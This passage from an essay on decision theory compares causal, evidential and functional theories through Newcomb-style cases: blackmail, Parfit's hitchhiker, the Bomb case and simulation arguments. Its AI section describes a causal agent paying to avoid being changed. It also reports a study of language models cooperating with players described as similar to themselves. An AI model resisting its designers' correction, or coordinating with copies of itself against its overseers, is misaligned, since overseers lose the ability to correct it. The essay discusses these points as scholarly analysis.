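The causal agent won't pay a dollar for the coin, even though she knows that she will die without it. She evaluates each city as if Death's location were independent of her choice. On that assumption, whatever *q* is, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500 or more to her, because it gives her at least an even chance of escaping without paying.

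This result is more awkward for the causal theory than its verdict on Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say that the million was never available to them, but here the causal agent could buy a chance of survival and declines. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of causal decision theory might buy the coin, so they add a case meant to apply to every standard version. In this case, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus. Dying there is worth $500 to her because she gets to talk with the gods afterwards, and surviving there is worth −$1 because of the cost of the climb. Going to either city is free and is worth $1,000 if she escapes Death and nothing if she doesn't. She would do better in Damascus than on Olympus wherever Death is, so causal dominance rules out the climb. A causal agent therefore goes to one of the cities and dies with nothing, while a functional agent climbs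 and dies with $500.

### Refusing to pay a blackmailer

In mechanical blackmail, the functional rule disagrees with both older theories. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. The blackmailer doesn't want to expose herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and the agent then receives a letter.

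Causal and evidential agents who get the letter both compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and pay. The blackmailer can foresee this, so both are worth blackmailing. A functional agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure output "refuse" on receiving such a letter. An accurate blackmailer would then have predicted the refusal and never started the program.

The blackmailer need not be perfect. Let *e* be the probability that she wrongly expects payment from someone who would refuse. The expected losses are then:

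- Paying: $1,000, because the blackmailer always targets people who would pay.
- Refusing: *e* × $1,000,000.

Refusing is cheaper when *e* is below 0.001, or 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, someone disposed to refuse loses $900 on average, so a functional agent refuses. At 0.11% the average loss is $1,100, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second rate as 0.011%, evidently a slip, since refusing would then cost only $110 on average.)

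If the blackmailer's error rate is 0.09%, a functional agent refuses to pay even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because an agent who is disposed to refuse loses less on average than one who pays. Under Lewis's rule she should pay, because the rule evaluates the act in her actual situation, where paying saves her $999,000.

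### Why it mattered for AI

Few people have a duplicate or meet an excellent predictor, but Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to encounter both, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, add that a system's own programmers may be its predictors. If the programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether the system will cooperate with them, it already faces a Newcomb-like problem. Soares and Fallenstein also thought that testing could not show how a highly capable system would behave in situations its makers had never imagined, so the makers would need to understand in theory why its decisions should be good.

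Soares and Fallenstein showed that letting an AI correct its own decision theory only partly solves the problem. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that an AI that takes both boxes would rewrite itself to take one if it expected to face Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagined an agent that uses causal decision theory and is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

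1. Before it is copied, the agent may rewrite itself. The copy will inherit any change, so rewriting itself to cooperate causes both to cooperate and raises its payoff from 1 to 2. The causal rule recommends the change.
2. If the agent misses that chance, both it and the copy may rewrite themselves after the copying. A change now affects only the agent that makes it. Each treats the other's decision as independent, so the causal rule recommends keeping the old program and defecting.

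A causal agent would therefore abandon causal decision theory for copies and predictions made after it rewrites itself, but keep it for those made before. Anyone with its original source code could exploit the difference. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has that code and can release a virus that will cost both sides $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident the agent will pay. The agent can make itself incapable of paying before he decides, and he takes that into account when he predicts its behavior.

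Under the functional rule, the agent should make itself unable to pay, because the researcher's model of its original program would do the same, and he would then leave the agent alone. Under the causal rule, the agent's present decision has no influence on what that model does. If the agent is sure that the virus is coming, losing the ability to pay would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to avoid being changed. A designer who dislikes this behavior therefore can't rely on a causal agent to correct it. The argument doesn't prove that the causal rule is irrational, since Lewis could say that the agent is right about what it can still influence.

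MIRI has since moved away from this research. MIRI (2024) reported that it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and began turning to public awareness and AI governance in 2023. It said it did so because alignment research, both its own and other people's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. It now wants governments to suspend work on the most advanced AI. MIRI (2025) said that it still supported a small amount of in-house technical alignment research.

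### Programs that read each other

A causal agent can sometimes secure cooperation without giving up Lewis's theory. Suppose two players in Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma each submit a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts. One player submits a program that leaves the $1,000 if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise takes it. If the second player submits the same text, both get $1,000,000. If she submits anything else, the first program takes the $1,000 and she gets at most $1,000.

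Her choice of program causally affects what the other program does, so she has a causal reason to match it. Game theorists call the result a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. Cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because two programs that always take the thousand are also in equilibrium. The arrangement also requires the players to choose their programs before the programs read each other. It gives twins no reason to cooperate under the causal rule if neither can influence the other in this way.

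AI systems may have information that they tend to behave alike but no access to each other's code. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues tested whether this information makes large language models cooperate. They tested nine models on five games, sampling each decision ten times. In the prisoner's dilemma, they told each model that its similarity to the other player was 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100%.

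With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its responses, but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

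The models' written reasoning suggests that most of the cooperation was self-interested. Kundu and colleagues had another language model classify the reasons, and it found that the models appealed to their own payoffs throughout but rarely to the players' joint welfare. The share of responses arguing that similar reasoners should expect to choose alike rose with the similarity score, reaching 96%. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason as Lewis would, treating the other player's choice as outside its control even when the similarity score was 100%.

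These results describe what models do, so they can't settle whether Lewis or his critics are right about what is rational. Kundu and colleagues leave that question open, noting that a causal decision theorist who regards the similarity as mere correlation will defect at any score. Some of the cooperation would be hard to defend under any of the three theories. When the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognized it as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. An evidential decision theorist would ignore such a score, because matching coin tosses are no evidence of matching choices.

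## Where the two sides part

Lewis called the argument over riches a standoff. Yudkowsky and Soares think wealth can settle it if people compare the theories on *fair problems*, in which the payoffs depend only on what the agent does or would do, and not on how she decides. They count Newcomb's problem as fair by this standard. They grant that no decision theory does best on every problem. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to anyone who follows evidential decision theory and nothing to anyone else. Functional agents would then get nothing, through no fault in their reasoning.

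Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theory appears to beat its rivals across fair problems, and that they have failed to construct a fair problem where it loses. They also admit that they can't yet define fairness formally. To show the difficulty, they imagine someone who keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes any player who acts as the copy does. The game seems fair by their informal definition, because the payoffs depend only on what the player does, but the functional agent always loses, while a causal agent may win. They would rather compare the functional agent's result with that of a causal agent who has to act differently from a copy of itself, but they have no general method for converting one game into the other.

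In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees no neutral definition of a fair problem that would give Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares the result they want. (He had refereed their paper for a journal, which rejected it.) A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. If "depends" means evidential dependence, agents who follow evidential decision theory will often do better. People who disagree about decision theory will therefore disagree about which problems are fair.

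### Wealth held and wealth created

In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow looks for a causal theory that keeps some connection between rationality and money. The paper is a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Their predictor is right 90% of the time. Erica calculates that if they each played the game repeatedly, she would average $900,000 a game and Chloe $101,000.

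Chloe accepts the figures but objects that they mix money the predictor supplied with money the players' choices brought in. She adds that nobody thinks an heir is a wise investor just because he is rich. She proposes counting only *wealth created*, meaning how much more a choice brings, on average, than the alternative would have brought in the same circumstances.

Erica tests this on another game, in which the player takes one of two envelopes. Envelope Y always holds $20. Envelope X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is again right 90% of the time.

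| Choice | Average winnings | What the alternative would have brought | Wealth created |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One box | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Envelope X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Envelope Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Chloe has to take X because it wastes less, and she accepts that she ends up with half as much money as Erica. Her measure weights each state by how likely it is given the choice, so it is a new causal rule rather than Lewis's. It lets two-boxers claim a kind of success, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that leaving the thousand deserves credit for the million.

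Schwarz had earlier tried to turn the taunt against one-boxers. His 2012 blog post *Poor one-boxers* describes a pensioner who cares only about how much he can spend today. Each morning he gets a payment and then faces a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in the transparent box and $100 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor is about 99% accurate. The morning payment is $1,000 if the pensioner took both boxes the day before, and $100 if he took one. He already has today's payment when he chooses, and he doesn't care about tomorrow's, so an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both. On most days the evidential agent has $200 to spend and the causal agent has $1,010.

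Schwarz thinks it would be unfair for the two-boxers to gloat, because they owe the money to the payment scheme and not to better choices. He thinks the one-boxers' taunt is unfair for the same reason. He is right to say only that his story "seems to come close" to the reversal that Lewis believed impossible, because the extra $900 goes with yesterday's choice, and a one-boxer can deny that it has anything to do with today's. Functional agents arguably avoid the trap, because the same procedure also made yesterday's choice, and an agent who considers its output on both days has a reason to take both boxes.

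### The bomb

The disagreement about wealth is partly about which agents to compare. Functional agents, who refuse to pay blackmailers, may receive fewer threats than causal agents, but they do far worse once threatened. Schwarz prefers to judge a theory by how its followers do in a given situation, however they got there, but admits he can't prove this test is better.

Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, makes the other test attractive. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Causal and evidential agents would both keep their money once they were safe. They know this, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them to die. A functional agent would pay, so she gets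 the ride. Yudkowsky and Soares say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed their theory.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives a case where the same kind of reasoning looks much worse. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and put nothing there if she predicted Left. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and that the bomb is therefore in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect anyone's later dealings with you.

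Functional decision theory recommends Left. If your procedure had output "Left," the simulation would have too, there would have been no bomb, and you would have saved $100. Causal and evidential agents take Right. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know exactly what each act will bring you, choose the one that brings the most.

The best reply comes from Abram Demski, who commented on MacAskill's draft. He judges a policy by what one could expect from it before learning what the predictor did. Suppose that burning to death is as bad as losing *D* dollars. The expected losses are then:

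- Taking Left even when there is a bomb in it: *D* divided by a trillion trillion.
- Taking Right when there is a bomb in Left: almost exactly $100.

Taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski compares the person looking at the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at very good odds and lost, which doesn't show that the bet was bad.

MacAskill doubted that earlier expectations should count. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answered that the best policy, even judged in advance, is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer. Judging policies in advance therefore usually leads to the same choice as acting on what you have learned, though Bomb is one of the exceptions.

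This makes the recommendation coherent, but the comparison with gambling is weak because the gambler can't take back his bet, whereas you can still take Right. Functional decision theorists have to explain why you should stick to the policy when you can see that following it will kill you. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an agent should act as she would ideally have committed herself to act. This won't persuade anyone who thinks that a commitment you never made doesn't bind you.

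MacAskill suspects that the two sides are answering different questions. Utilitarians often distinguish what makes an act right from the rules people should live by, and he thinks causal decision theory can assess both. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates. The best sort of person to be also depends on the world. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, you would want your daughter to follow another theory. Schwarz adds that a designer can protect an agent who follows causal decision theory from blackmail by changing what the agent cares about. If the agent is proud enough to prefer ruin to paying, blackmailers have no reason to target her.

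Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that they would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them. A man in his place who followed causal decision theory would stay childless and have a much better life. The appeal to policies is less convincing here, because the man owes his existence to his father's policy and not to his own. A reader objected that the father must have reasoned about *his* father, and so on, which makes the story contradictory if every generation is certain to make the same choice. Schwarz replied that he had not assumed this certainty.

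### Broken laws and false mathematics

Functional agents reach their conclusions by supposing something mathematically impossible. If a decision procedure outputs "refuse" on a certain input, it does so as necessarily as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. An agent who asks what would happen if it output "pay" is supposing that a mathematical truth is false. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians already reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

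Schwarz is less hopeful. Mathematicians suppose falsehoods when they argue by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. Supposing that the procedure outputs "both boxes" would therefore imply that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and every other claim as well. Functional decision theorists need a principled way to keep the first conclusion and reject the others. They also have to say whether the procedure's answers to other problems stay the same under the supposition. If those answers can change, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another.

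MacAskill also questions when two systems count as computing the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The two machines compute different functions if the sign means "negative" in that country, but the same function in different notation if it means "positive." MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which function a machine computes, and so no fact about whether a predictor ran your decision procedure. Demski agrees that this is a serious problem but thinks we need such facts anyway, for instance to decide which systems can suffer.

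Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this whole line of criticism by saying that causal agents imagine impossible things too. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature allow an agent only one action, yet she still has to imagine taking others. Lewis dealt with this problem in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). Suppose the past and the laws together guaranteed that he would keep his hand down. If he had raised it, either the past would have been different or some law would have failed, and Lewis held that a law would have failed. In the nearest possible world where he raises his hand, everything matches our world until shortly before he does so, when a small miracle happens. He denied that this gives anyone the power to break laws. He was able to raise his hand, and if he had, some law would have failed beforehand, but raising his hand would not have caused the failure.

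Schwarz rejects the comparison because a world with slightly different laws is at least logically possible, while a world with different arithmetic is not. When a causal agent considers taking one box, he says, she imagines a world where her procedure outputs "one box," not a world where it outputs one answer and she does something else.

Lewis's small miracles raise a separate problem. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed describes a bet that he thinks a causal agent is certain to lose. Suzie believes in determinism, and she must choose between two bets on a proposition P by raising or lowering her hand. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will now lower her hand.

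| | P is true | P is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She raises her hand | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| She lowers her hand | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie can't affect what happened in 10 million BC. Whether P is true or false, raising her hand pays $9 more, so the causal rule recommends raising it. But she knows before she chooses that if she raises her hand, P is false and she loses $1, and that if she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. Lewis's account of counterfactuals misleads her because the nearest world where she does otherwise has the same distant past as ours, so P's truth value is the same there. She therefore takes into account a $10 prize that she could win only if a law of nature failed.

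In *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) propose a repair that keeps Lewis's dependency hypotheses but tells agents to give no weight to any outcome they are certain would require breaking a law of nature. Suzie therefore ignores the possibilities of winning $10 and losing $10. She would then lose $1 by raising her hand and win $1 by lowering it, so she lowers it. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor can make mistakes, so all four outcomes are consistent with the laws and the agent still takes both boxes. Some causalists reject the repair and tell Suzie to raise her hand, a verdict Sandgren and Williamson find hard to believe.

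The repair seems to give up something Lewis wanted. If the laws of nature made the predictor infallible, the agent would have to rule out finding the million when she takes both boxes and finding nothing when she takes one. The amended rule would then recommend taking one box, whereas Lewis would take both however reliable the predictor was.

### If you might be the replica

When Lewis proposed prediction by replica, he didn't ask how the person could know she wasn't the replica, and his decision theory set aside agents with such doubts. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, takes up the question and argues that the right choice under causal decision theory depends on the predictor.

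Any predictor we could build today would have to base its predictions on the categories people belong to. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet and reading. A predictor with access to church lists, library records or bowling scores might be right 80% of the time, which is more than enough for the causal and evidential rules to disagree. A resident doesn't know which of these influences connects her choice with the prediction. Whichever it is, she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one, and Neal thinks she should take both.

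Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate a person's thoughts in detail to be right 99.99% of the time. He assumes functionalism, the view that a mind is conscious because of how it works, not what it is made of. A good enough simulation of you would then be conscious and would think it was standing in front of two boxes. You couldn't tell whether you were the simulation or the person, so Neal gives each possibility a credence of one-half.

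If you are the person, taking one box costs you $1,000, as it always did. If you are the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. The expected gain from taking one box is therefore

½ × (−$1,000) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,500,

and a causal agent takes one box. She would do so even if her credence that she was the simulation were only 0.1%.

Functionalism isn't enough by itself. Neal also has to assume that the simulation cares what the real person wins, because it will presumably end soon after choosing and never spend the million itself. He thinks it would be bizarre for the simulation not to care, since it can't rule out being the real person. Without this assumption, the causal rule again recommends taking both boxes. It also recommends both if simulations aren't conscious, because you would then know that you weren't one.

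Neal's causal agent may often choose as a functional agent does. MacAskill objected that functional decision theory seems to recommend two-boxing when a predictor relies on something like whether people are Scottish or English, since such a predictor runs nothing resembling their decision procedure. Demski was willing to accept two-boxing in some such cases. But when a predictor has an accurate model that isn't conscious, or when the agent is sure she is the real participant, a functional agent still takes one box while Neal's causal agent takes both.

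Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly, because quantum physics rules out an exact copy. A program on an ordinary digital computer, however, is easy to copy exactly. Neal doesn't assume that an AI system should choose as a human should, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs of one program would be two conscious beings or one.

Duplicates can also exist without any predictor, as in Leslie's case of the distant double who throws a stone whenever Leslie does. A later proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, extends the idea to a universe big enough to contain many agents who reason much as you do. On this view, you should help with their goals because doing so is evidence that they are helping with yours. Lewis's rule gives you no reason to cooperate, since nothing you do affects them.
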